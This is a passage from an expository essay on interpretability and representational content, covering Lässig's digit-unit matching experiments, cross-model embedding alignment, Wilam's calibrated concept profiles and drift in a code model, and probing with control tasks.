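### Recovering the digits in scrambled networks

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Francesco Lässig tested whether trained networks have this asymmetry. He defines the ambiguity of a representation $R$ as $H(I|R)$, the uncertainty about its interpretation $I$ that remains once we know $R$. If $n$ interpretations are equally likely, the ambiguity is $\log_2 n$ bits. In the example above, six possible labellings give an ambiguity of about 2.6 bits, two give 1 bit, and one gives zero.

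Lässig used networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. Each network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units, and ten output units, one for each digit. He made 1,000 untrained networks, 1,000 with ordinary training, and 1,000 trained with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the hidden units at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The two trained groups recognised digits almost equally well.

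Each output unit has 50 incoming weights. Lässig shuffled the output units and compared their weights by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 divided by 5 × 5, or 0.96. Ten output units have 45 such similarities, one for each pair.

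He then tried to identify the units in two ways. For geometric matching, he made a reference table by averaging the similarities from five networks whose units he had labelled. For each of ten test networks, he tried all 10! orderings of the units and kept the one whose similarities were closest to the reference. He also trained a decoder, a small transformer, on the similarities from 800 networks and tested it on 200 others. In *Consciousness and Unambiguous Representations*, an earlier account of the decoder experiment, Lässig explains that he calculated the similarities for the decoder because it didn't learn to find them from the raw weights in the time he spent training it.

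| Training of the network | Units that matching identified | Units that the decoder identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 38% | about 25% |
| Dropout | 100% | about 75% |

Guessing would identify 10%. Lässig suggests that dropout makes output units for similar digits share more of their inputs, which makes each digit's position relative to the others more distinctive.

The standard deviation across the test networks was 0.44, close to the maximum of about 0.49 that is possible with an average of 38%. So matching must have identified nearly all the units in some networks and almost none in others.

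Several controls support the view that the decoder relied on relations. With only two output units it did no better than guessing, as expected, because the single similarity between two units is the same for both and can't distinguish them. When Lässig gave the decoder only the target unit's own similarities, without those among the other nine, its accuracy fell substantially. Matching also worked well when the reference and test networks had different hidden layers (two of 50 units, two of 25, or one of 100). A similar decoder could tell whether a network had learned digits or clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for networks trained with dropout and 84.3% for those trained ordinarily.

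Lässig also looked at the input units, each of which receives one pixel. A decoder used the similarities among these units' outgoing weights to predict each pixel's distance from the centre of the image. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in distance it predicted, was 0.844 for networks trained ordinarily, 0.695 for networks trained with dropout and about zero for untrained networks.

This is less than recovering a pixel's position, since all four corners are equally far from the centre. The decoder may also have learned partly to recognise weights that were still random. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels at the edges are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, and training never changes the weights from an input that is always zero.

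### Turning accuracy into ambiguity

Lässig converts these results into an ambiguity reduction score, which is meant to be 0 when a representation leaves every interpretation equally likely and 1 when it leaves only one. For the digits he uses Fano's inequality, which gives the most uncertainty that can remain when a method identifies one of $K$ possibilities with accuracy $A$:

$$\text{score} \ge 1 - \frac{h(1-A) + (1-A)\log_2(K-1)}{\log_2 K}$$

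Here $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question when one answer has probability $p$.

With ordinary training, $A = 0.383$ and $K = 10$. To identify a unit given the method's answer, we need $h(0.617) = 0.960$ bits to learn whether the answer is right. In the 61.7% of cases where it is wrong, we need at most $\log_2 9 = 3.170$ more bits to learn which of the other nine digits is correct, which adds at most 1.956 bits on average. The total is at most 2.916 bits, compared with $\log_2 10 = 3.322$ bits without the answer, so the score is at least 1 − 2.916/3.322 = 0.122. The true score could be higher if the errors follow a pattern, for example if the method often confuses 4 with 9 but rarely with 0.

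We can use the same formula to check the claim that more relations mean less ambiguity. Lässig gave the decoder between two and ten output units from networks trained with dropout. It identified 79.1% of units when there were five and 73.6% when there were ten. He points out that these figures are about 4 and 7.4 times the accuracy of guessing. But the formula gives a score of about 0.50 in both cases. The larger set provides more bits of information because there is more to find out, but it removes nearly the same proportion of the uncertainty.

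The score for pixels has a more serious problem. Lässig's formula is

$$\text{score} \ge \frac{\log_2\!\big[1/(1-R^2)\big]}{\log_2(2\pi e)},$$

which assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the distances have a variance of 1. For $R^2 = 0.844$ this gives 2.68/4.09, or about 0.65. If the variance is $\sigma^2$, however, the denominator becomes $\log_2(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, and the variance depends on the unit in which we measure distance:

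| Unit of distance | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation (about 4 pixels) | 1 | 0.65 |
| One pixel | 15.85 | 0.33 |
| Ten pixels | 0.16 | 1.87 |
| The width of the image | 0.02 | −1.75 |

The decoder is equally good in every row. A score above 1 would mean that it removed more uncertainty than there was, and a negative score would mean that it added uncertainty. The formula fails because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of measurement. It would be better to report the reduction in entropy, which does not depend on the unit. Under the same bell-curve assumption, this reduction is half the numerator, or about 1.34 bits.

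### What the labels contribute

The perfect score for dropout is the most striking result, but it comes from ten test networks. A method that failed on one network in ten would still get all ten right about 35% of the time, which is a reason to test more networks. The larger test of the decoder already shows that the similarities contain a lot of information about the digits.

It is harder to decide what that information shows about content. Matching needs five networks that somebody has already labelled. Suppose they had labelled the unit for each digit with the next digit up, and the unit for 9 with "0". Matching would then call every 3 unit "4", and it would still score 100% if we marked its answers against the same labels. Its accuracy therefore shows that it can transfer labels from one network to another, whether or not those labels are right.

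The method also starts with a list of ten candidates. Lässig acknowledges that he measures $H(I|R,C)$, where the context $C$ includes the fact that the units stand for MNIST digits. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* calls this limitation practical rather than fundamental, because a decoder trained on many kinds of network might infer the context, as one decoder already does for digits and clothing.

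But some ambiguity would remain however many networks we trained the decoder on. Lässig's networks receive the pixels as 784 separate inputs, with nothing to indicate which pixels are neighbours. We could train a network on mirror images of the digits, moving each starting input weight to the mirrored input and keeping everything else the same. Every hidden unit would then receive the same signals as before, so training would produce the same output weights. No decoder could use those weights to determine whether a unit represents a 3 or a mirror-image 3. The same is true if we scramble the pixels of every image in one fixed way, so that the digits look like noise. To tell these cases apart, we have to know which part of the image each input is connected to, and that is a fact about causes outside the network.

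Matching can also fail when there is no ambiguity within a network at all. Here are the similarities in two imaginary networks, each with one unit for cats, one for dogs and one for cars:

| Pair of units | Reference network | Test network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cat and car | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Dog and car | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Neither network has a symmetry, and one labelling of the test network fits the reference perfectly. But that labelling calls the cat unit "dog", the dog unit "car" and the car unit "cat". Lässig therefore measures whether the same asymmetrical structure recurs across training runs. Ordinary training may score 38% because the structure varies between runs, in which case the score is weak evidence of how determinate the content is in any single network.

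Even within one network, the similarities depend partly on the arbitrary scale of each hidden unit if the hidden units are ReLUs. Suppose two output units have incoming weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives a cosine similarity of zero. Dividing the first hidden unit's activation by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the weights become (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose similarity is 0.98. In practice, training from similar starting points probably keeps the scales of hidden units comparable, which would explain why matching works. In that case, the similarities depend on how the network was trained as well as what it computes.

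### The structuralist's answer

Structuralists about content hold that what a state represents depends on its relations to other states. They can reply that the five labelled networks only help us translate. On this view, the unit's content is its position among the other units, and "3" is our name for that position. We could then call it "4" by convention without changing its content.

This answers the worry about wrong labels, but it implies that units for 3s, for mirror-image 3s, and for 3s that we had scrambled into noise would all have the same content, because they have the same position. The imaginary test network is a harder case. Its cat unit has the position that the dog unit has in the reference network, so a structuralist who compares positions across networks has to say that it represents dogs, although it responds to cats. It seems more reasonable to say that relations must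 be asymmetrical to fix content, but that something else has to connect the structure to cats and dogs.

Lässig wants content to be fixed from the inside because he is interested in consciousness. The same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it, but the brain state of someone who sees a red square can't equally well be the state of seeing a green one. A decoder inside the brain wouldn't explain this, because it would only translate one code into another. Lässig concludes that any brain activity that explains an experience must represent the content of that experience unambiguously, which he calls the intentionality constraint. He considers it necessary for consciousness but probably not sufficient, and he doesn't claim that his digit networks are conscious.

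To show how relations could help, he describes a picture of a square stored as a list of 25 values. We can't tell from the list alone that the values form a 5 by 5 grid. If we also record which values are neighbours, we can rebuild the grid, but in eight different ways, because rotating or flipping a grid doesn't change which cells are neighbours. A square in the middle of the picture looks the same in all eight, but if the picture were of an arrow, we couldn't tell whether it pointed left or right.

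Lässig also distinguishes two kinds of structuralism about experience. On the more common view, an experience has its content because of how it relates to all the other experiences the person could have had. He prefers the view that content depends on relations that exist at the moment of the experience, since the experience is already definite then. His experiments don't test this view directly, because they compare weights, which he describes as representing only the possibility that units interact. He suggests using correlations between neurons' activity instead, but a correlation describes how neurons behave over many moments, so it has much the same problem.

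The argument from consciousness also assumes that experience depends only on what happens inside the brain, and *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* makes its conclusion conditional on that assumption. Even if this is true of experiences, Putnam's story about twater suggests that it is false of many thoughts, because two people with matching brains can be thinking about different liquids. So the case of the red square gives us little reason to expect that the content of a digit unit depends only on what happens inside the network.

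### Matching models without paired examples

Lässig compared networks that had learned the same task from the same images. Other researchers have compared systems with much less in common and often found matching structure too. These matches are better evidence that the structure comes from the world, because different systems are less likely to share quirks produced by a particular training procedure.

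Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched classes of images with words by comparing image models with language models. An image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a language model does the same for text. Schnaus and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each class of object, such as cats or aeroplanes, and measured the distances between classes within each model. They then searched for the pairing of image classes with words that made the two sets of distances most alike. With ten classes, the best type of image model reached 80% accuracy on one dataset and 100% on another, compared with 10% for guessing.

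Accuracy fell as Schnaus and colleagues added classes, even though they had used the correct pairings to select groups of classes that were likely to match. They name symmetry as one source of ambiguity and point out that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, hardly appear in pictures. They also found that correct pairings gave more similar structures than shuffled ones even for networks with random weights, so some of the shared structure must be present in the pictures and texts before the models learn anything.

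Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and translated individual texts between language models without a list of candidates. They trained a translator, vec2vec, on a million text embeddings from each of two models, with no text in common. They trained it to produce embeddings that resembled real ones from the other model, kept their distances from one another, and returned to their original values when translated back. On new texts from the same source, the translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of about 8,000 others in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models.

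The results were less consistent for medical records, where the figure ranged from 1% to 100%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair of models and kept the best result. Still, the method revealed what some private emails were about from their embeddings alone, which an arbitrary assignment of contents would be very unlikely to do.

Brain scans provide similar evidence for people. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. They learned to translate one person's responses into another's from photographs that only one of the two had seen, using only rotations and reflections, which leave all distances unchanged. When tested on 515 photographs that everyone had seen, the translation identified the right one 78% of the time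 on average, compared with 0.2% for guessing. So the relations among one person's responses are a good guide to the relations among another's, as a structuralist about experience would hope.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for some of this agreement. It concerns models that learn by predicting their own encoding of one view of something from another view. If two such models receive different renderings of the same world, and their pairs of views are related in the same way, they are solving the same problem in different coordinates. By the paper's theorem, their solutions will be the same up to a rotation. The type of training seems to matter as well as scale, since a text model trained this way aligned better than language models 660 times its size.

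Real models only partly meet these conditions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) confirms that more capable language models are more similar to vision models, including among newer models, as long as the captions used to compare them are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model are still much less similar than two models of the same kind. Gröger and colleagues showed that these similarities also need to be corrected for model size.

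Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that different systems share a structure but deny that it must be the fundamental structure of reality. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar positions in their models, near the words for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons don't exist. In their view, the structures match because of a common cause, which is how people experience the world and then talk about it, draw it and photograph it. They also warn that standard training methods could impose some of the similarity, and that even a photograph records only what human eyes can see. On this account, matching structures are evidence of a shared origin, and words and images get their content from that origin.

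### Whether language models use the structure

A language model that has learned only from text is a good test of these ideas. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. They argue that it could do this without knowing what "coconut" means. The philosopher Anders Søgaard disagrees. He argues that words people use together tend to refer to things that occur together, so a model of the words will mirror the structure of the world. Ramidi and Scharp add that an octopus with a camera could work out what some of the words refer to by comparing the structure of its pictures with that of the messages.

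In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) holds language models to Shea's requirement that a system exploit the structure it shares with the world. Later processing has to be sensitive to the relations among the model's internal states, and the match between those relations and the world has to help explain why the model succeeds at its task. In an example Williams takes from Shea, neurons might differ slightly in colour in a way that mirrors something in the world, but the brain doesn't exploit this match because nothing in it responds to the neurons' colour.

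Lässig's similarities seem to fail the first requirement, because the network gives its answer by comparing the activations of the ten output units, and no later component compares the units' weights. In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) think a system represents something only if it can also evaluate its information, for example by detecting that two sources conflict. The digit networks have no second source, so they can't detect such a conflict.

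An experiment by Merullo and colleagues suggests that some language models use relations between their internal states, rather than merely having them. They found that when a model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular vector to the activations, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the output moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

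The second requirement is harder to test because text has a structure of its own. Abdou and colleagues found that similarities among language models' activations for colour words partly match similarities in how the colours look. But people also use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar sentences, and the activations may reflect only that. Williams uses an example to distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

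He proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on the structure of the real world or the statistics of text. Researchers would adjust its activations to match first one and then the other more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. The test is possible because the two structures differ often enough. For example, people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. For a model trained only to predict text, better performance means more probable text, but the model might still rely on real geography to produce it.

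Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment in 2023. They found directions in two language models that correspond to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true location, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing the activations closer helped slightly. But Chen and colleagues didn't try the same with a structure taken from text. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although they had chosen models trained only to predict text. A better test would include cities such as London and New York, which are far apart on the map but often appear in the same sentence.

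## Making the reading of a neuron a calibrated measurement

Researchers need to know which parts of a network respond to cities or digits before they can move a city's activations or compare the units for two digits. What they find can depend on the inputs they try. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), a labelling method gave one unit of an image network the label "pool table" on one collection of photographs and "airplane" on another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in a language model that seemed to encode a different concept in each of three collections of sentences. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes such illusions partly to looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

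*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) proposes treating the reading of a neuron as a measurement. Researchers would have to state which population of inputs the reading is about, its unit, and the smallest change they can detect over training. They would also need evidence that the numbers come from the network and not just from the inputs or the arithmetic.

### From prompts to a profile

The method shows which neurons respond to a named construct, such as Python's `for` loop, which repeats some steps for each item in a list. It uses three sets of prompts:

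| Set | What the prompts contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | the construct in its role | `for x in prices:` |
| B | the same token in another role | `# wait for the reply` |
| C | ordinary code, with no construct singled out | `total = price * 2` |

A program generates the prompts and logs every choice it makes. It samples their other features, such as variable names, nesting and length, at the rates found in a large collection of real Python files. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) had already used prompts that show a keyword without its usual syntax.

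Wilam records each neuron's activation at the construct's first token, averages it over set A and over set B, and subtracts the set B average from the set A average. Averaging removes the quirks of individual prompts, and subtracting removes the response to the word "for" itself.

The differences are hard to compare because neurons work on different scales. Suppose one neuron averages 3 on set A and 2 on set B, while another averages 40 and 30. The second difference is ten times larger, but it may be small for a neuron whose activation always varies a lot. Wilam therefore restates each activation $x$ as

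$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's average and spread on set C at the same kind of position. If the two neurons have spreads of 0.5 and 20, their differences become 2 and 0.5. The list of these differences, one for each neuron, is the calibrated concept profile. Rescaling a neuron by ten, as we did with the alarm's unit, leaves its entry unchanged because its spread also grows by ten.

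### A unit of noise

A second draw of prompts gives a slightly different profile. Wilam calls the two draws twins and uses the distance between their profiles as a unit of noise:

$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. If we draw each profile as an arrow of length 1, $d$ is the distance between the tips. Twins with a cosine of 0.98 are $d = \sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ apart. If the profiles from two stages of training have a cosine of 0.5, they are $d = \sqrt{1} = 1$ apart, which is 5 noise units.

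This measures how clearly a change stands out from the noise, not how large it is. For a construct whose twins have a cosine of 0.995, $d$ is 0.1, so the same distance of 1 would count as 10 units. The formula also leaves out the length of the arrows, so Wilam measures the size of a response separately.

Wilam builds each construct's prompts from eight basic shapes, such as a loop that counts through a range of numbers. Both draws use the same eight shapes, so the noise unit captures the effect of new names and surroundings but not the effect of new shapes. Wilam found the unit too small for stating margins of error, so he calculates those by resampling the shapes.

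### Checking the instrument on a code model

Wilam applied the method to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 neurons of the kind he reads. He listed 206 constructs and built prompts for 188 of them, with 720 prompts per set in each draw. He then excluded 19 of the 188, leaving 169, because the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, didn't give each of them the same first token often enough. For example, it often merges brackets and other symbols with their neighbours.

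Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, warns that a faulty instrument of this kind returns a plausible number instead of an error. Wilam runs nine checks before reading a model:

| Check | Result for OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Compare the two draws | median cosine of 0.986 |
| Add prompts until the profile stops changing | 56 of 720 are enough for a cosine of 0.99 (median) |
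| Lengthen the prompts | affects 2.4% of a construct's neurons (median), but 49% for `for` and 55% for `with` |
| Change the mixture of surroundings | moves the profile by 2.34 noise units (median) |
| Compare the margins of error with the difference between draws | margins too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Compare the other constructs that appear in sets A and B | too different for all eight statements checked |
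| Shuffle the A and B labels | real profile 10.7 times as strong as the shuffled one's 95th percentile (median) |
| Compare two halves of the same set | real profile 12.8 times as strong, by the same standard |
| Change the minimum allowed spread | moves the profile by at most 0.035 noise units |

A model has to pass only the shuffling and halving checks. The other results limit what researchers may conclude. For example, they shouldn't compare `for` across prompts of different lengths. The check on surrounding constructs also shows that some of the response to `for` may come from statements that often appear near loops. When Wilam corrected for this, the `for` profile moved by 2.95 noise units and the `with` profile by 5.50.

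Changing the mixture shifted the profiles by 2.34 units, more than twice the effect of redrawing the prompts, and only 4 of the 188 profiles moved by less than one unit. But the noise from redrawing is small, and the median cosine between the old and new profiles was still about 0.91. So a typical profile stays mostly the same when the mixture changes, though its details change by more than chance would explain.

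The choice of yardstick, meaning the averages and spreads from set C, also matters. Wilam calculates them separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far through the prompt it is. He calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries the construct's carriers. Two draws of prompts agree on about 84% of the carriers, compared with 5% for two random sets. When he used fewer kinds of position, the median overlap between the new and old carriers was between 73% and 87%, depending on the yardstick. Under some yardsticks, the overlap was lower than that between two draws for most or nearly all constructs.

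### Following the neurons through training

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed the 169 constructs through two trillion tokens of training. He had predicted that a construct's carriers would eventually stop changing, but this did not happen for any construct.

The model's performance settled much earlier. For 16 constructs, Wilam could measure how well the model predicted tokens that the grammar largely determines, such as the colon at the end of a `for` line. The loss on these tokens had mostly stopped falling after the first 4% of training, but the model came to depend more on whichever neurons were carriers at the time. Removing them raised the loss more than removing a random set of the same size did, and the median difference grew from 0.06 nats (the unit of loss) near the start to 0.25 after 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. An extra 0.40 nats multiplies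 the probability of the right token by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67.

Redrawing the prompts changes about 16% of a carrier set. Late in training, a further 30% of the set changed over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. Of the neurons that left a set, 57% came back at some later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set, but no set returned as a whole. By the end, only 14% of the carriers from the 84-billion-token mark were still carriers, and Wilam couldn't distinguish the effect of removing that old set from that of removing random neurons.

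Two kinds of evidence make the failure to settle credible. When Wilam added artificial settling to the data, his test found more than 99% of abrupt cases, although it missed gradual ones that began after about 500 billion tokens. He also fixed errors that would have produced the result he expected. For example, twelve constructs first seemed to settle at the same late checkpoint, but only because the last checkpoints were compared with closer neighbours. Still, the evidence comes from a single training run of one model.

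Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for what stays the same when individual components change. Here the model's performance stayed the same, but the list of neurons changed. If a researcher identifies the neurons that carry `for` as the vehicle, that identification holds only for the checkpoint where they read it. Anyone who monitors a model through labelled neurons should repeat the reading after further training.

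The measured size of a response depends on the units. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the raw size of the response to `for` fell by 48%, while the standardised size rose by 5%. Standardising divides the response by the neuron's ordinary spread, which also shrank. Wilam reports size in raw units for this reason. But raw size depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron, so a smaller raw response is weak evidence that loops matter less to the model.

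### When two instruments should agree

Regnault could rule out a thermometer design if two instruments of that design disagreed. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) applies a similar standard to models trained to measure something. An admissible realization is a variation in the procedure, such as another training run or set of sensors, that is still meant to measure the same quantity. Switching from air temperature to surface temperature would not be admissible, because it changes the quantity being measured. A measurement is stable if all admissible realizations agree, apart from differences like Celsius versus Fahrenheit.

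Žliobaitė trained two simple models to estimate temperature from partly different sets of chemical sensors. On later data, the models had similar average errors, similarly reliable margins of error and similar robustness to added noise. But the gap between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature.

Suppose, for example, that one model reads 11 degrees when the temperature is 10 and 29 when it is 30, while the other reads 9 and 31. Both are always wrong by 1 degree, so a test of average error can't distinguish them. Yet the first reads 2 degrees higher than the second when the temperature is 10, and 2 degrees lower when it is 30. Someone who replaced one with the other would see the reading change by 2 degrees even if the temperature stayed the same.

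Žliobaitė concludes that neither model's output then counts as a measurement of temperature. That seems too strict when both models can be corrected against a good thermometer. The conclusion is more reasonable for the inside of a network, where no independent instrument shows what a neuron represents and we have to rely more on agreement.

Sparse autoencoders show how hard the standard can be to meet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features, which researchers then label. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that large autoencoders for one language model shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in their random starting weights. These autoencoders are clearly admissible realizations, so most of the features depended on which autoencoder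 was used as the instrument.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on a smaller model and found better agreement. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others. Features that almost never reappeared mattered less to the model's predictions, and they lay in a region of activation space that did reappear. Two autoencoders can therefore find the same region but divide it into different features. In that case, a claim about the region is better supported than a claim about any single feature in it.

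Wilam's method avoids this problem because it trains no second network. His two draws of prompts are also admissible realizations, and they agree closely. But they share eight shapes and a source of ordinary code, so any bias from the shapes or the code would affect both draws.

The mixture of prompts is a harder case because whether the shift of 2.34 noise units is a failure of stability depends on what Wilam wants to measure. If he wants to measure the response to `for` loops in general, the shift is a failure, because another reasonable mixture is an admissible realization. If he wants to measure only the response to loops in the population he declared, it isn't a failure, because another mixture changes the target. Declaring the population lets him make this narrower claim, but researchers who make it can't then drop the population and talk about "the model's `for` neurons".

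### Which choices are conventions

Wilam lists six choices on which every reading depends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* distinguish undisputed conventions, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, from choices that conventionalists claim are conventions too. By the stricter standard, on which a convention never changes what we are saying about the network, very little on the list qualifies:

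| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Two draws that share their shapes | changes the estimate of noise |
| How the program generates prompts | changes what is measured |
| The yardstick for ordinary activation | changes which neurons count as carriers |
| The collection of real code | changes what counts as ordinary, by an unknown amount |
| Rules for naming | the 5% cut is a convention, but the token at which to read is not |
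| Which part of the network to read | changes what is measured, by an unknown amount |

The 5% cutoff is a convention because someone who prefers 1% can agree about every neuron's entry and simply use "carrier" for fewer neurons. Wilam tried six cutoffs, and the set of carriers did not stabilize under any of them.

Choosing a yardstick for neurons' responses is like the choice of thermometer liquid that Mach discussed. The yardstick determines when two neurons count as responding equally strongly, just as the liquid determines when two rises in temperature count as equal. Dividing a neuron's response by its ordinary spread is one reasonable standard. Another is how much the response affects the rest of the network, and the two standards could rank the same neurons differently.

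The sign of an entry is also arbitrary. Each neuron in OpenCoder multiplies two numbers, and we can reverse the sign of one of them, along with the neuron's outgoing weights, without changing the model's output. An entry of 2 then becomes −2, and the neuron would drop out of a list of the most positive entries. It would stay in a list of the largest entries regardless of sign, so researchers who want a list that doesn't depend on such choices should ignore the sign.

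### From a response to a content

A stable profile shows that certain neurons respond differently when `for` starts a loop, but not that they represent loops. Even before training, when its weights were random, OpenCoder produced profiles with a typical cosine of about 0.71 between two draws of prompts. Any network that passes on differences between its inputs will respond to some of them repeatably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that repeatable scores on a psychological questionnaire don't determine what it measures.

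A neuron with a large entry for `for` might represent that a loop starts here, that a keyword starts this line, or that a colon is due before the line ends. All three hold throughout set A and usually fail in set B, so the profile gives little reason to prefer the first. Comparing constructs can help, because "a loop starts here" is a poor candidate if the neuron also has large entries for `while` and `if`. Carriers of `for` are most common among neurons that carry many other constructs, and three neurons carried all 169 at the end of training.

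Wilam doesn't claim that neurons are concepts, and Wilam's comparisons suggest that the carriers as a group don't follow the content "for loop" very closely. The model uses one token for an indented `for` and another for a `for` at the start of a line. The two tokens mean the same in Python, but their carriers overlap by only 49%, when about 84% was possible. The carriers of `for` in a loop overlap by about 25% with those of `for` in a list comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list. Both figures are well above the 5% expected by chance, so the carriers partly reflect the role and partly the token.

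The encyclopedia also discusses Denny Borsboom's definition of validity, which says a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. By that standard, the profile is a plausible measure of how a neuron's activation depends on the construct. To treat it as a measure of content, we would need a further argument that content is what varies. In Rochford's terms, the profile is evidence about a neuron's reflection but doesn't establish what the neuron's target is.

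If a neuron is active at the word "for" in a comment, that activation raises the average over set B and so lowers the neuron's entry. The entry falls by the same amount whether the neuron misrepresents the comment as a loop or represents something broader that includes both.

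## Testing content by probing and intervention

Simple probes and interventions leave open what a unit represents, just as a neuron's average response does. Researchers have since developed stricter probes and interventions, which rule out more of the possible contents.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may predict a property accurately because the probe itself has learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them.

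To measure this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model that produces a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 categories, such as noun and verb. Hewitt and Liang then created a control task by randomly assigning one of the same categories to each word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might always count as category 17. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

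| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is so good at memorising that we can infer little about ELMo from its success. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may exist only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

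*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised the design, giving the example of "love", which can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, whereas real parts of speech depend on context. So the control task measures how well a probe memorises words, which isn't quite the same as how well it could learn grammar without ELMo's help.

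Researchers can also design a control to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state occurred. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

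According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is reasonable if "encode" means only that a simple probe can read the property from the activations. But the engine alarm shows that high selectivity can't establish which property the activations represent. The probes for temperature, voltage and danger are all perfectly accurate on a working car and too simple to memorise random labels, so all three are highly selective.

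### Three conditions and their tests

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that a claim about representation needs more than a probe. She proposes three conditions, which she regards as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a full definition:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the property | Train a probe that predicts the property on new inputs |
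| The system uses this information to perform its task | Make the property harder to read from the activations, and see whether the output gets worse |
| The activations can misrepresent the property | When the output is wrong, change the activations so that probes read the true value, and see whether the output improves |

Harding uses probes in all three tests because nobody can look up how the later layers read an activation. A probe stands in for those layers, so it should read activations in a way they plausibly could. This gives control tasks a clearer purpose, since a probe that works by memorising is a poor substitute if the later layers don't.

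The output also has to change in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a language model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers make it harder to read from the model's activations whether the subject is singular, and the model then gives each word 50%, that is evidence that it was using this information. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output may be worse, but the model is still using the information that the subject is singular.

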